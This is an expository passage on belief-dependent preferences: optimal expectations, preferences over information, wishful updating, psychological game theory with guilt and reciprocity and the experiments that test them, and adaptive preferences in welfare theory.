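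In Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, the beliefs themselves are the object of choice. People enjoy optimism while they wait, but optimism also leads them to worse decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker suppose that a person's probabilities strike the best balance between the two. If everything of value happens in the second of two periods, and we ignore discounting, the quantity to maximise is

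well-being = ½ × (expected utility by the person's own probabilities) + ½ × (expected utility by the true probabilities).

The first half is the pleasure of looking forward, and the second is what the person can really expect to get.

Suppose a novelist's book has a true chance of success of 0.2. Keeping their day job will give them a utility of 10 if the book succeeds and 6 if it fails. Quitting to write full time will give them 14 if it succeeds and −6 if it fails. They will keep the job as long as they think the chance of success is no more than 0.75, the point at which both plans have an expected utility of 9.

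| Believed chance of success | Plan | Utility looked forward to | True expected utility | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Keep the job | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.75 | Keep the job | 9 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| 1 | Give it up | 14 | −2 | 6 |

The best belief is 0.75. Up to that point optimism does no harm, because it doesn't change what the novelist does. When people can adjust a choice by small amounts, a little optimism does change it, but Brunnermeier and Parker show that the loss is typically tiny compared with the added pleasure of anticipation. They therefore predict that people will be most realistic where mistakes do a lot of harm.

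Nobody performs this calculation consciously. Brunnermeier and Parker describe the process as hard-wired, and their agents do not know that their beliefs are biased. The agents also cannot believe in impossible outcomes, so only someone who has a lottery ticket can be sure of winning. They update their initial probabilities by the ordinary rules, which is why Brunnermeier and Parker call their proposal "a theory of prior beliefs for Bayesian rational agents". Savage let people start from any probabilities, while Brunnermeier and Parker predict which ones they will start from.

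The novelist nevertheless breaks Binmore's rule that beliefs, wants and opportunities must not depend on one another. The figure of 0.75 depends on both the utilities and the options. If giving up the job were impossible, optimism would do no harm, and the best belief would be 1. Probabilities inferred from the novelist's choices among one set of options therefore may not predict choices among another. Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, reports a proof by Ran Spiegler that people in this model can change how they rank two options when a third becomes available.

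In Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's model, according to Salonia, the agent instead chooses how likely it is to forget a piece of news, and later takes its own forgetfulness into account. Suppose a patient is equally likely to be healthy or ill. Ill patients always receive bad news but forget it half the time, and healthy patients never receive any. A patient who remembers no bad news is either healthy (probability 0.5) or ill and has forgotten the news (probability 0.25), so their probability of being healthy is 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.67. If ill patients always forgot bad news, remembering none would give a patient no information about their health, and the probability would stay at 0.5.

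This patient applies Bayes's rule correctly to what they remember, so forgetting cannot raise their average belief. Half the time they are healthy, a quarter of the time they are ill but have forgotten, and a quarter of the time they are ill and remember it, so the average is 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5. Forgetting helps someone whose feelings follow √p, for the same reason that avoiding the test does. It can also help someone without such feelings, if confidence will keep them from giving up on a task later. In Bénabou and Tirole's models, the self that forgets and the self that acts have different preferences and in effect play a game against each other. Salonia objects that this leaves it unclear which self's preferences an economist should use to judge whether the person is better off.

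### Opposite feelings, identical choices

Eliaz and Spiegler proved that two Bayesians who maximise their average feeling may make exactly the same choices about what information to seek, even though one likes to believe they are healthy and the other likes to believe they are ill.

The patient whose feeling is p² is happier the more likely health seems. A second patient, whose feeling is p² − 2p, is unhappier the more likely health seems, falling from 0 when certain of illness to −1 when certain of health. Without the test, the second patient's feeling is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. With it, the average is ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) = −0.5. The test raises the average feeling by 0.25, the same as for the first patient.

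The argument also holds for a less accurate test. If a result is right 80% of the time, the patient ends up with a probability of 0.8 or 0.2, each equally likely, and the average is still 0.5. The average of a Bayesian's possible later beliefs always equals the present belief. The extra term, −2p, therefore contributes −2 × 0.5 = −1 on average whichever test the patient takes, or if they take none, so it cannot affect the choice.

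Adding or subtracting any multiple of each state's probability from a person's utility over beliefs doesn't change which information they choose. A feeling proportional to the probability of health, for example, is what a person would have if they cared about being healthy but had no feelings about the belief itself. Choices of information therefore reveal the curvature of this utility, but not its slope. In Eliaz and Spiegler's example, a patient may have a disease that allows a long life of poor quality or one that allows a short life of good quality. The patient's choice of tests would not reveal which of the two they would rather have.

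With Mr Smith's bets, state-dependent utility hid his probabilities. Here, Eliaz and Spiegler take the patient's probabilities as known, and still cannot tell which belief the patient would like to hold.

Experiments can detect which kinds of information people prefer, as well as whether they seek or avoid it. Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond (2023), in *Skewness and Intrinsic Preferences for Information*, found a strong preference for positively skewed information, which offers a small chance of very good news and a larger chance of slightly bad news. For example, a source might have a one-in-five chance of raising someone's belief in a good outcome from 0.5 to 1, and a four-in-five chance of lowering it to 0.375. They found the same preference in field studies.

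### The patient who wants to know only when things look good

A patient might understandably welcome accurate tests when they are probably healthy and avoid them when they are probably ill. Eliaz and Spiegler proved that no utility function over beliefs can produce this pattern in a Bayesian, at least in its full form.

Because the slope doesn't matter, we can adjust any patient's curve so that certain health and certain illness both have a value of 0. A fully revealing test is then worth 0 whatever the patient believes beforehand. Now take a patient who is 90% sure of being healthy and prefers the full test to every alternative. One alternative is a partial test with a 7/8 chance of proving that they are healthy and a 1/8 chance of lowering their probability to 0.2. (The average is 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.9, which must match the starting probability.) The partial test is worth 1/8 of the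 curve's value at 0.2. Since the patient prefers the full test, that value cannot be above 0. If the same patient started at 0.2, staying ignorant would therefore be worth no more than 0, and they would have no reason to avoid the full test. The same reasoning works for any other starting point.

The proof depends on comparing the full test with partial ones. It would be consistent for a patient to prefer the full test to no test at 0.9 and no test to the full test at 0.2, if the adjusted curve were below 0 at 0.9 and above 0 at 0.2. But that patient would have to like the partial test best at 0.9. So the model allows for people who get tested when they feel well and stay away when they feel ill, as long as no partial test is offered, and data on who takes a single test would not refute it.

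Eliaz and Spiegler found a similar difficulty with flattery. A student might prefer a lenient supervisor, who sometimes praises bad theses, to an honest one, and an honest one to a harsh one, who sometimes condemns good theses. The lenient supervisor gives praise more often, but a Bayesian student knows this and takes less comfort from the praise. Eliaz and Spiegler proved that the model cannot produce this ranking in every student who thinks their thesis is probably good, even when the two biased supervisors rarely mislead anyone.

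They considered no longer averaging the feelings, but saw no principled way to choose a replacement. They also considered letting feelings depend on the earlier belief as well as the later one, so that a 0.5 probability of a good outcome is a relief after 0.2 and a disappointment after 0.9. They objected that the earlier belief was itself once the later one, so it is unclear how far back to go. They also pointed out that no choice could show whether a person would rather arrive at 0.5 from 0.2 or from 0.9, because nobody chooses their starting belief.

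The second route has turned out better than they expected. *Dynamic information preference and communication with diminishing sensitivity over news* (Duraj and He, 2024) studies a Bayesian who feels each change in belief as a gain or a loss. These feelings grow less than proportionally with the size of the change. If a gain of size x feels like √x, raising a belief from 0.5 to 1 in one step feels like 0.71, but raising it in two equal steps feels like 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Splitting a loss likewise makes it feel larger, so such a person wants good news in instalments and bad news all at once. Two people who disagreed about which news was good could therefore ask for different things, and an observer could tell them apart, though the observer would be relying on an assumption about how feelings scale with changes in belief.

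Eliaz and Spiegler preferred the third way out, giving up Bayes's rule. In their example, a person treats every test as if it were infallible. Suppose a test comes back healthy for every healthy patient and for half of the ill ones. A patient whose initial belief that they are healthy is 0.5 has a 0.75 chance of a healthy result, which would make them certain they are healthy. Their average belief after the test is therefore 0.75 instead of 0.5. The slope now matters, because someone who likes believing they are healthy gains from this test and someone who dislikes it loses.

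### When a payoff tells you something

Two attempts to ground these preferences in choice consider agents who care what they learn, but not how those agents might distort it. Rommeswinkel, Chang and Hsu (2023) start from Savage's theory and add that people can learn from the payoff they receive. For example, the owner of a painting might choose between two bets on whether it is a fake. The first pays 10 dollars if it is a fake, and the second pays 9. Both pay the same amount, z, if it is genuine. When z is 10, the first bet pays 10 either way, so the owner learns nothing from it, whereas the second reveals the truth. A curious owner may choose the second, giving up a possible dollar to find out. When z is 9, only the first bet reveals the truth, so the owner prefers it.

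Savage's sure-thing principle forbids this switch. If two acts have the same consequence in some event, the preference between them must not depend on what that consequence is. Rommeswinkel and colleagues show that valuing knowledge conflicts with this principle and with several of his other axioms. In their replacement theory, an act's value is its expected utility plus a separate value for what its payoffs would reveal. They take the conflict as a reason to doubt that rational people must satisfy Savage's axioms, and the owner of the painting does seem sensible.

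Yucheng Liang's 2017 theory, as Salonia describes it, works similarly but combines Savage's uncertain states with lotteries at known odds. Both theories can recover a person's initial probabilities if the person's feelings about information are separate from those about prizes. Neither deals with biased updating. Liang also encountered the limit that Eliaz and Spiegler had found, because the theory can determine feelings about beliefs only up to terms that average out.

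### Paying to remove an option

Salonia takes up Eliaz and Spiegler's suggestion and lets people shift their beliefs towards the ones they like. To detect this, he considers choices between "contingent menus", which specify, for each state of the world, the set of options a person will later be able to choose from. An investor deciding whether to open a banking app faces such a choice. If they open it, they learn how the market is doing from the balance and prices they see, which also determine what they can do next. If they don't, they learn nothing and can do nothing.

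The investor first decides whether to look, then sees the menu and picks something from it. When they see the menu, they use Bayes's rule to work out what it implies, but they are also tempted to act as if they had received the news they would most have liked. They cannot wish away conclusive evidence, so if the news has ruled out a good market, they treat it as impossible.

The value of a menu is the highest value, over the acts f on it, of

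(true expected utility of f) + α × (wishful expected utility of f) − α × (the best wishful expected utility on the menu).

The number α measures how strong the temptation is. Suppose that, after the news, the investor thinks the market is good with probability 0.4. Buying shares gains 10 if the market is good and loses 10 if it isn't, so buying is truly worth −2, and holding back is worth 0. Under wishful beliefs, the market is certainly good and buying is worth 10. (We can leave out the pleasure or pain of the news itself for now, because it is the same whatever the investor does.) If α is 0.1, buying scores −2 + 1 − 1 = −2 and holding back scores 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The investor resists, but the effort lowers the score by 1. If α is 0.5, holding back scores −5 and buying still scores −2, so the investor gives in and buys.

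An investor who foresees this would prefer to get the same news without being able to buy, perhaps by handing the account to an adviser. That would give them a utility of 0, so they would give up 1 unit of utility for it in the first case and 2 in the second. A Bayesian would never give up utility to remove an option in this way.

Salonia's theorem shows that people behave according to this formula exactly when their choices satisfy eight axioms. Most are close to standard axioms, but two are distinctive. The first weakens the independence axiom, under which someone who prefers one plan to another should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Mixing can change what a person learns from seeing a menu. If one plan offers a certain menu only in good markets and another offers it only in bad ones, a person who sees that menu after the two plans are mixed learns much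 less about the market. Salonia therefore requires independence only where any menu the plans share would carry the same information in each.

The second axiom, strategic rationality for best likelihood, restricts the source of the temptation. If the same act is best given both the actual news and the news the person would most like, then extra options must not make the person worse off. When the probability that the market is good is 0.8, buying is best in both cases, so the investor should not pay to remove any option. Without this axiom, the urge to buy might come from a passing taste for risk or an error in handling probabilities.

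### What the menus reveal, and what they cost

The options that people pay to remove show what they want to believe. An investor who wanted to hear that the market was bad would be tempted to sell, and would pay for protection against selling. By Salonia's uniqueness result, choices between contingent menus determine the news a person would most like, along with their initial probabilities, the strength of the temptation (except where the news is already what they wanted), and the utility of every outcome under every piece of news, up to a single choice of zero and unit.

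The last claim seems too strong. Suppose two investors both start with a 0.5 probability that the market is good, and are equally tempted by the belief that it is. One gets 4 units of pleasure from being sure of it and the other gets 10, and for both the pleasure is proportional to the probability. Their true beliefs average 0.5 whatever information they look at, so the pleasure adds 2 to every plan for the first investor and 5 for the second. Salonia argues that such differences must show up in their choices, because wishful beliefs don't average out in the same way. But the formula both adds and subtracts the pleasure of the wishful belief, so it cancels and the two investors would make identical choices. Contingent menus can show which belief a person longs for and how much it tempts them to act on it, but not how much they enjoy it.

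Even the direction of the investor's feelings is revealed only if temptation affects their updating. If α is 0, they update perfectly, and the direction is as hidden as it was for Eliaz and Spiegler's patients.

The theory has other limitations. One axiom requires people to rank prizes in the same way in every state, which rules out Mr Smith and many patients. People must also foresee their own wishful thinking, and Salonia cites evidence that most people with inconsistent plans are at least partly aware of it. Finally, as long as the news leaves a good market possible, the tempting belief is the same whether its true probability is 0.4 or 0.04, and only α can reflect the difference.

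It is also puzzling how one person can hold both the true belief and the wishful one. Salonia raises this problem for theories in which people trade accuracy for comfort, since someone who can weigh the two must already know what is accurate. Brunnermeier and Parker avoid the problem by keeping the process unconscious. Salonia's investor has both beliefs in mind at once, and Salonia suggests that the investor might be revising their initial opinion instead of misreading the news. An initial opinion is subjective, so it may not be something that can be wrong. This makes the investor look more reasonable, but it is odd to revise an opinion about the past because of what one would like to be true now.

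If people do bend their beliefs, others can exploit this. Salonia adapts a standard example in which a prosecutor decides what evidence a judge will see. The judge starts with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. If the prosecutor produces incriminating evidence against every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, the judge convicts 60% of the time. If the judge would like to be sure of guilt and α is 0.2, a probability of 0.4 is enough, and the prosecutor can get a conviction 75% of the time. Two judges with different wishes could see the same evidence and reach different verdicts.

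Some evidence suggests that people want help with their future selves. A 2025 study by Derksen and colleagues, which Salonia mentions, found that medical appointments made at-risk people more likely to get tested. This fits the theory, but ordinary procrastination would explain it equally well.

Salonia sketches a more direct experiment, based on the finding that people dividing money with a stranger often decline free information about how much of their gift will arrive. In his model, the giver enjoys thinking that the gift does good. With 10 dollars to divide, the best gift is 10 − 1/e, where e is the share the giver expects to arrive. If e is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, an uninformed giver expects 0.5 and gives 8 dollars. After a vague signal, a giver who gets carried away would act as if the share were 0.8 and give 8.75, so they might prefer not to look. The experimenter could let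 people see the signal on condition that they first write down what they will give after each possible result. Someone who refuses the signal alone but accepts it with this commitment is worried about how much they would give after seeing it, while someone who refuses it either way may simply not want to know.

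## What happens in games when payoffs depend on the players' beliefs?

Salonia's giver cared about their own belief that the gift did good. People can also care about what others believe. A taxi passenger may feel guilty about tipping less than the driver expects. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, describe such a passenger's utility as the money they have left, minus a penalty for each dollar the tip falls short of the driver's expectation. Suppose the passenger has 20 dollars and the penalty is 1.5 per dollar. If the driver expects 4 dollars, tipping 4 gives a utility of 16 and tipping nothing gives 20 − 6 = 14. If the driver expects nothing, tipping nothing gives 20. The best tip changes with the driver's belief, even though the passenger's money and the penalty per dollar stay the same.

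### Why an ordinary game needs fixed payoffs

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends partly on what the others do. To write one down, a theorist lists the players, their possible moves, and a payoff for each player at every point where the game can end. These payoffs are utilities, so they should cover everything the player cares about, including fairness and other people's welfare. The theorist works out what the players will believe about each other and how they will play only after setting the payoffs.

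Binmore calls the two stages modelling and analysing, as Lehtinen (2011) discusses in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*. Keeping them apart stops a theorist from changing the payoffs halfway through to get a more convenient answer.

A player's beliefs about the others' moves are part of what the analysis is meant to find. If the payoffs depend on those beliefs, the theorist can't finish specifying the payoffs before working out the beliefs, or the reverse. Ordinary game theory allows players to be unsure about each other's tastes or abilities, but *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) explains that this is a different problem. Tastes, abilities and the players' beliefs about them are given from outside the game, while beliefs about how people will play come from the analysis.

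In 1989, John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which a player's payoff depends on both how the game ends and what the players believe. In equilibrium, each player does as well as possible given their beliefs, and everyone's beliefs are correct, including their beliefs about other people's beliefs.

In one example, a woman can send a man flowers or chocolates. He likes both, and she enjoys surprising him. If he is sure she will send one, she sends the other, so his belief is wrong and this is not an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, she sends each with probability 1/2 and he thinks them equally likely. Fixed payoffs for flowers and chocolates could not make this the only equilibrium. When only one player moves and has finitely many options, fixed payoffs always make at least one option best, and choosing it is an equilibrium.

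### A trust game with guilt

Suppose a truster can stay out, which gives both players 5 dollars, or trust the other player, the trustee. The trustee can then share, which gives them 10 each, or keep the money, which gives the trustee 14 and the truster nothing. If both care only about money, the trustee would keep the money, so the truster stays out and they get 5 each instead of 10.

Now suppose the trustee would feel guilty about letting the truster down. Let q be the truster's probability that the trustee will share. The truster then expects 10q dollars from trusting. If guilt costs the trustee half the amount the truster expected, keeping is worth

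14 − ½ × 10q = 14 − 5q

to the trustee. Sharing is worth 10, so it is best when q is at least 0.8. The trustee can't observe q and has to rely on an estimate of it, which is a belief about a belief.

This game has an equilibrium with trust and another without it. If both players take sharing for granted, q is 1 and keeping is worth 9, so the trustee shares and the truster does better by trusting than by staying out. If both take keeping for granted, q is 0 and keeping is worth 14, so the trustee would keep and the truster stays out. There is also an equilibrium in which the trustee shares with probability 0.8. The material payoffs and the trustee's sensitivity to guilt are the same in all three equilibria.

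Many ordinary games have several equilibria, but it is unusual that this one does, because the trustee moves last and knows exactly what each option will pay. With fixed payoffs, nobody's expectations could affect such a choice. Keeping would have to be worth less than 10 to explain the first equilibrium and more than 10 to explain the second, so no fixed value can explain both. The independence of value fails because the value of "14 for me and nothing for you" depends on what the other player expected.

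Sometimes the truster's move reveals enough about q to determine what the trustee will do. If q were below 0.5, the truster would expect less than 5 dollars from trusting and would stay out, so a trustee who sees the truster trust can infer that q is at least 0.5. For the trustee in the example, keeping could still be worth as much as 14 − 2.5 = 11.5, so this inference doesn't guarantee that sharing is best. But if guilt reduced the trustee's payoff by the whole amount the truster expected, keeping would be worth at most 14 − 5 = 9. The trustee would then share, and a truster who followed this reasoning would trust.

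The 1989 theory could not represent this argument, because it let payoffs depend only on the beliefs players held before the game began. Battigalli and Dufwenberg extended it to beliefs that players revise during the game. They also dropped the requirement that players reach an equilibrium, since people who meet once may have no way to form correct beliefs about each other.

### Reciprocity and disappointment

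Guilt gives the trustee a reason to share with someone who expects it. Reciprocity, the wish to treat people as kindly as they treat you, can have the opposite effect. In a model by Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg outline, a player's kindness is the amount they expect to give the other player minus the average of the most and the least they could have given.

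By trusting, the truster expects to give the trustee 14 − 4q dollars, while staying out would give 5. The kindness of trusting is half the difference, which is 4.5 if q is 0 but only 2.5 if q is 1. Someone who trusts while expecting to lose everything is being more generous than someone who expects to get 10 back. The trustee's own kindness is 5 for sharing and −5 for keeping. In the model, the trustee's utility is their money plus the product of the two kindness figures, multiplied by a number for how much reciprocity matters to them. With 0.1 as that number, the two motives compare as follows:

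| Truster's belief | Guilt: share | Guilt: keep | Reciprocity: share | Reciprocity: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain the trustee will keep (q = 0) | 10 | 14 | 12.25 | 11.75 |
| Certain the trustee will share (q = 1) | 10 | 9 | 11.25 | 12.75 |

The guilty trustee does what the truster expects, and the reciprocating trustee does the opposite. So if the reciprocating trustee had a definite plan and the truster correctly predicted it, the trustee would want to change it, as in the flowers and chocolates example.

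Disappointment makes a payoff depend on a player's own plans. Suppose someone can take $0.70 for certain or gamble on an even chance of $2 or nothing. They gain one unit of utility for each dollar they receive and lose one for each dollar by which the result falls short of what they expected. If they planned to take the sure money, taking it is worth 0.70, and switching to the gamble is worth 1 − ½ × 0.70 = 0.65. If they planned to gamble, they expected $1, so gambling is worth 1 − ½ × 1 = 0.50, and switching to the sure money is worth 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. In both cases, they do better by following their original plan.

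### Can anyone measure such payoffs?

Binmore takes the behaviourist view that payoffs in games are revealed preferences. Lehtinen objects that choices made within a game cannot define its payoffs, because players never get to choose among all the outcomes. The trustee, for example, chooses between sharing and keeping, but cannot choose the outcome in which the truster stays out. In an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth. His preference between being accepted and being refused matters a great deal to the decision, but he could not reveal it by choosing, even outside the game, because Elizabeth decides whether to accept him.

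An observer who instead elicits players' utilities before the game, by offering them choices between outcomes, can get those utilities wrong. Suppose the trustee can either split 20 dollars equally with a stranger or take 14 and leave the stranger nothing. The stranger hasn't trusted anyone and expects no money, so the trustee takes the 14 without guilt. An observer who concluded that the trustee always prefers keeping to sharing would wrongly predict that the trustee will keep the money when the truster is sure of getting 10 dollars. Lehtinen, citing Francesco Guala, connects this problem to state-dependent utility. People's preferences may depend on the setting, and an observer has to elicit their utilities outside the game.

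We also cannot separate the trustee's guilt from their beliefs by watching the game. If guilt reduces the trustee's payoff by a fraction g of what the truster expected, the trustee shares when g × q is at least 0.4. Someone who shares may be moderately prone to guilt and think the truster very confident (g = 0.5 and q = 0.8), or very prone to guilt and think the truster moderately confident (g = 0.8 and q = 0.5). As with Mr Smith's bets, the choice depends only on the product of the two numbers.

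Binmore gives the same answer as he did for Pandora's umbrella, and counts "keeping, and feeling guilty about it" as a different outcome from "keeping with a clear conscience". Lehtinen replies that the theorist cannot tell from choices alone which of these outcomes the player faces. It is easy to guess that people value umbrellas more in the rain, but harder to know how much someone minds that another player was uncooperative.

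Battigalli and Dufwenberg would ask people what they believe and pay them for accurate answers. They dismiss the view, held by some economists, that beliefs are only a device for representing choices, though they admit that measuring beliefs well is difficult. If it can be done, a theorist can still finish modelling a game before analysing it. The theorist fixes in advance the rule that keeping is worth 14 − 5q, and the analysis then determines the belief q. This keeps modelling separate from analysis, but it doesn't make value independent of belief, because the rule itself contains q.

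Guilt is also hard to measure because a trustee who shares to avoid it never feels it, so asking how guilty they feel would miss the motive. In a 2011 brain-imaging study, Luke Chang and colleagues instead asked people how much guilt they would have felt if they had returned a different amount.

Some tests of whether payoffs depend on beliefs use only people's choices, without asking anyone to report a belief. In an ordinary game, what an observer learns after the game is over makes no difference. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe an experiment by Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi in which people privately rolled a die, reported a number from 0 to 5 and received that amount. If everyone were honest, each number would come up about 17% of the time, and if everyone cared only about money, they would all report 5. Instead, 35% reported 5 and 25% reported 4. Reporting 4 makes sense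 for someone who wants money but doesn't want to look like a cheat. When Uri Gneezy and colleagues let the observer see the true roll, people moved towards either telling the truth or lying as much as possible. These results suggest that people cared what the observer believed.

### Do people share because others expect it?

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested guilt aversion with a game much like the one above. The payoffs differed only if the trustee shared, in which case a die roll determined whether the truster got 12 dollars (with probability 5/6) or nothing, for an average of 10. A truster who got nothing therefore couldn't tell whether the trustee had kept the money. In some sessions, the trustee could first send the truster a written message.

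After everyone had chosen, Charness and Dufwenberg asked the trusters to guess what percentage of trustees had shared. They asked the trustees to guess the average guess of the trusters who had trusted, which measured what the trustees thought q was. Anyone whose guess was within five percentage points of the right answer earned $5.

| | No messages (45 pairs) | Messages from trustees (42 pairs) |
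|---|---|---|
| Trusters who trusted | 56% | 74% |
| Trustees who shared | 44% | 67% |
| Average guess by trustees who shared | 54% | 73% |
| Average guess by trustees who kept | 40% | 45% |

As guilt aversion predicts, compared with trustees who didn't share, those who shared thought that trusters expected more of them. The difference was statistically significant in all five versions of the experiment. Promises seemed especially important. When these sessions are combined with others in which staying out paid 7 dollars, 79% of the trustees who promised to share did so, compared with 33% of those who could have promised but didn't. Reciprocity alone would not explain this, because a truster who believes a promise expects the trustee to end up with less, and so looks less kind.

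*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment that used a double-blind procedure to reduce concerns about reputation. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals, which is evidence against the explanation that the trustees wanted to impress the experimenters.

More seriously, the trustees' choices may have shaped their guesses, as Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledged. People tend to assume that others are like them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Suppose half of all trustees always share, half always keep, and none ever feels guilt. If the sharers think that 70% of people share, the keepers think that 40% do, and both groups assume that trusters agree with them, their guesses will differ by 30 points, slightly more than the 28-point gap in the sessions with messages.

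In *Testing guilt aversion*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2010) avoided the problem by asking recipients for their beliefs, using a method designed to encourage honesty, and passing each answer on to the person who would decide how much that recipient got. They ran three experiments: a dictator game, in which one person divides some money and the other has no move, and two trust games, one with a hidden action like the one in *Promises and Partnership*. In all three, the correlation between the recipient's belief and the decider's generosity was close to zero. This result supports false consensus, which Ellingsen and colleagues had suggested as an explanation for the earlier correlations.

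This result does not prove that expectations have no effect. The experimenters did not tell recipients that their answers would be passed on, because recipients could then have exaggerated to get more money. The deciders knew this, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg worry that they might have wondered what else the experimenters were hiding. Opposite motives could also have cancelled out. In the trust games, high expectations would make guilt-averse people more generous and reciprocating people less generous. Reciprocity cannot explain the dictator game result, because the recipient has done nothing to reciprocate. But some people enjoy giving more than the other person expects, and high expectations make that more expensive, which could offset the effect of guilt.

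A simpler explanation for the effect of promises is that people dislike breaking their word. *Why do people keep their promises* (Vanberg, 2008) tested this by giving some people a new partner after they had exchanged messages. The new partner had also received a promise, but from somebody else, and did not know about the switch. Disappointing this partner should cause as much guilt as disappointing the original one, but it would not break one's own promise. Vanberg found that changes in what people thought their partners expected could not account for the effect of promises, and concluded that people value keeping a promise for its own sake. An ordinary game can represent that motive by subtracting a fixed amount from a player's payoff for breaking a promise, whatever anyone believes.

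Vanberg varied whether people had made a promise to their partner, but not what they thought the partner expected. In an experiment published in 2017, Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer varied this belief and found that it significantly affected whether people kept their promises. Their result is better evidence for guilt aversion than the original correlations, because the experiment created the differences in belief, rather than the participants' own dispositions. It is also compatible with the near-zero correlations that Ellingsen and colleagues found, since the people in those experiments had not promised anything. People may care about others' expectations mainly when they have encouraged those expectations. In that case, a model of the trustee could not treat the aversion to breaking a promise as fixed, because it would depend on how much the truster had believed the promise.

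## Which preferences should count when beliefs have shaped them?

To predict whether a trustee will share, an observer only has to know how the trustee's preferences depend on people's beliefs. Making the trustee better off is harder, because if different beliefs would have led the trustee to want something else, it is unclear which preferences to satisfy. People face the same difficulty when they know that a choice will change what they want.

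### Does a fence harm the fox?

Many economists judge a policy by how far it satisfies people's preferences, as do utilitarians who think welfare consists in getting what one wants. By this standard, fencing off the vine does not harm a fox that has stopped wanting grapes. Elster objected that the fox stopped wanting them only because it could not get them, so its lack of interest can hardly justify the fence. In the preface to Elster's book, Holton considers the extreme case, in which people's wants adapt completely to whatever they have. Every policy would then satisfy those wants, so a government could not choose between policies by asking which one satisfies them.

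Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, applied the objection to the Industrial Revolution. He imagined people who were content with village life until industry raised their incomes, and raised their wants even more. Some invented figures show the problem:

| | Village life | Early industrial life | Richer industrial life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility by the villagers' wants | 10 | 7 | 8 |
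| Utility by the industrial workers' wants | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The villagers prefer village life to early industrial life, and the workers prefer the reverse. We cannot tell from these rankings alone whether industrialisation was good. If the utilities are on a common scale, we can compare the villagers' 10 with the workers' 6 and conclude that people should have stayed in the villages.

Elster rejected this conclusion. The workers were more frustrated, but their wants no longer shrank to fit their circumstances, and he thought a large gain in autonomy could outweigh a small loss of satisfaction. If it could not, it would be hard to object to solving social problems with tranquillisers.

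This argument requires a way to tell which wants are autonomous. Elster admitted he had no general test, but he suggested some partial ones. If people are free to do something and know they are also free not to, they do not want it merely for lack of an alternative. A change in what is available should also not reverse someone's preferences between other things. For example, a fox that prefers raspberries to strawberries should not switch to preferring strawberries when it gives up on grapes. But wants can pass both tests and still come from envy or advertising.

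Elster also discussed a study of American soldiers, which found more frustration about promotion in the branches where soldiers had better chances of it. Good prospects may have led the soldiers to expect too much, in which case a utilitarian could dismiss their frustration as the result of a mistake. Or the prospects may have made the soldiers more ambitious, in which case the frustration should count in full. To decide how much weight to give the frustration, one has to separate what the soldiers believed from what they wanted.

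### Correcting the beliefs and keeping the tastes

The most common reply to the problem of mistaken wants is to satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed. Fumagalli (2025) supports a moderate version in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, which requires accurate information about the options and reasonably consistent preferences. A more extreme version uses the preferences people would have with complete information and unlimited reasoning ability. Critics object that such an idealized person would be so different from the actual person that the preferences of the first would be a poor guide to the good of the second.

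The moderate version works well for a fox that thinks the grapes are sour, because the fox will want them again once it learns they are sweet. It does not help a fox that has stopped wanting the grapes despite knowing they are sweet.

Elster makes a similar distinction with a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city. If the labourer moves, comes to prefer city life, and still prefers it after returning to the farm, the labourer has probably learned something, so the later preference should count for more. But if the labourer always prefers wherever they currently live, trying both has not produced an informed preference. Elster also doubts that more experience is always better, because he thinks people who grew up alternating between town and country would know more about both but have "less character".

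Even the claim that informed people have one set of corrected preferences assumes that beliefs and tastes are separate. An agent that learns two facts by conditioning ends up with the same probabilities whichever fact it learns first. If its utilities for fully described outcomes never change, it also ends up with the same preferences. But if learning affects its tastes, its final preferences can depend on the order.

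Suppose a medical student values a career in surgery at 8 and one in general practice at 7. The student will learn that surgeons lose more patients than most people think, and also that they save more. Hearing about the deaths halves whatever enthusiasm the student has for surgery at the time, and hearing about the rescues adds 4. The value of surgery then depends on which fact comes first:

- deaths first: 8 falls to 4, then rises to 8
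- rescues first: 8 rises to 12, then falls to 6

The student has the same information in both cases but chooses surgery in the first and general practice in the second. More facts about surgery would not show which preference is the corrected one. Calling such tastes irrational because they depend on the order in which the student learned the facts would be a judgement about tastes, and the proposal was to correct only beliefs.

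A more cautious reply is to use only the comparisons that hold in every order of learning the facts. If the student values a career in research at 5, surgery is better than research whichever fact comes first. Fumagalli defends a similar approach by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who count one option as better than another only if a person never chooses the second when the first is available. This approach does not rank surgery against general practice. Fumagalli thinks that people's choices are usually consistent enough for us to work out their informed preferences. That is plausible for everyday purchases but less so for careers, where what people learn along the way often affects what they care about.

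Another version relies on what a fully informed adviser would want for the person. According to Norlin (1995), this adviser would have to understand each possible life imaginatively as well as intellectually. Norlin reviews an objection from the philosopher Connie Rosati, who argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Understanding so much might change what the adviser cares about, and the student could reasonably ask why the adviser's new tastes should matter. Some defenders require the adviser to consider what would be good for the student as the student is now. Even so, two advisers who learned the same facts in different orders might give the same student different advice.

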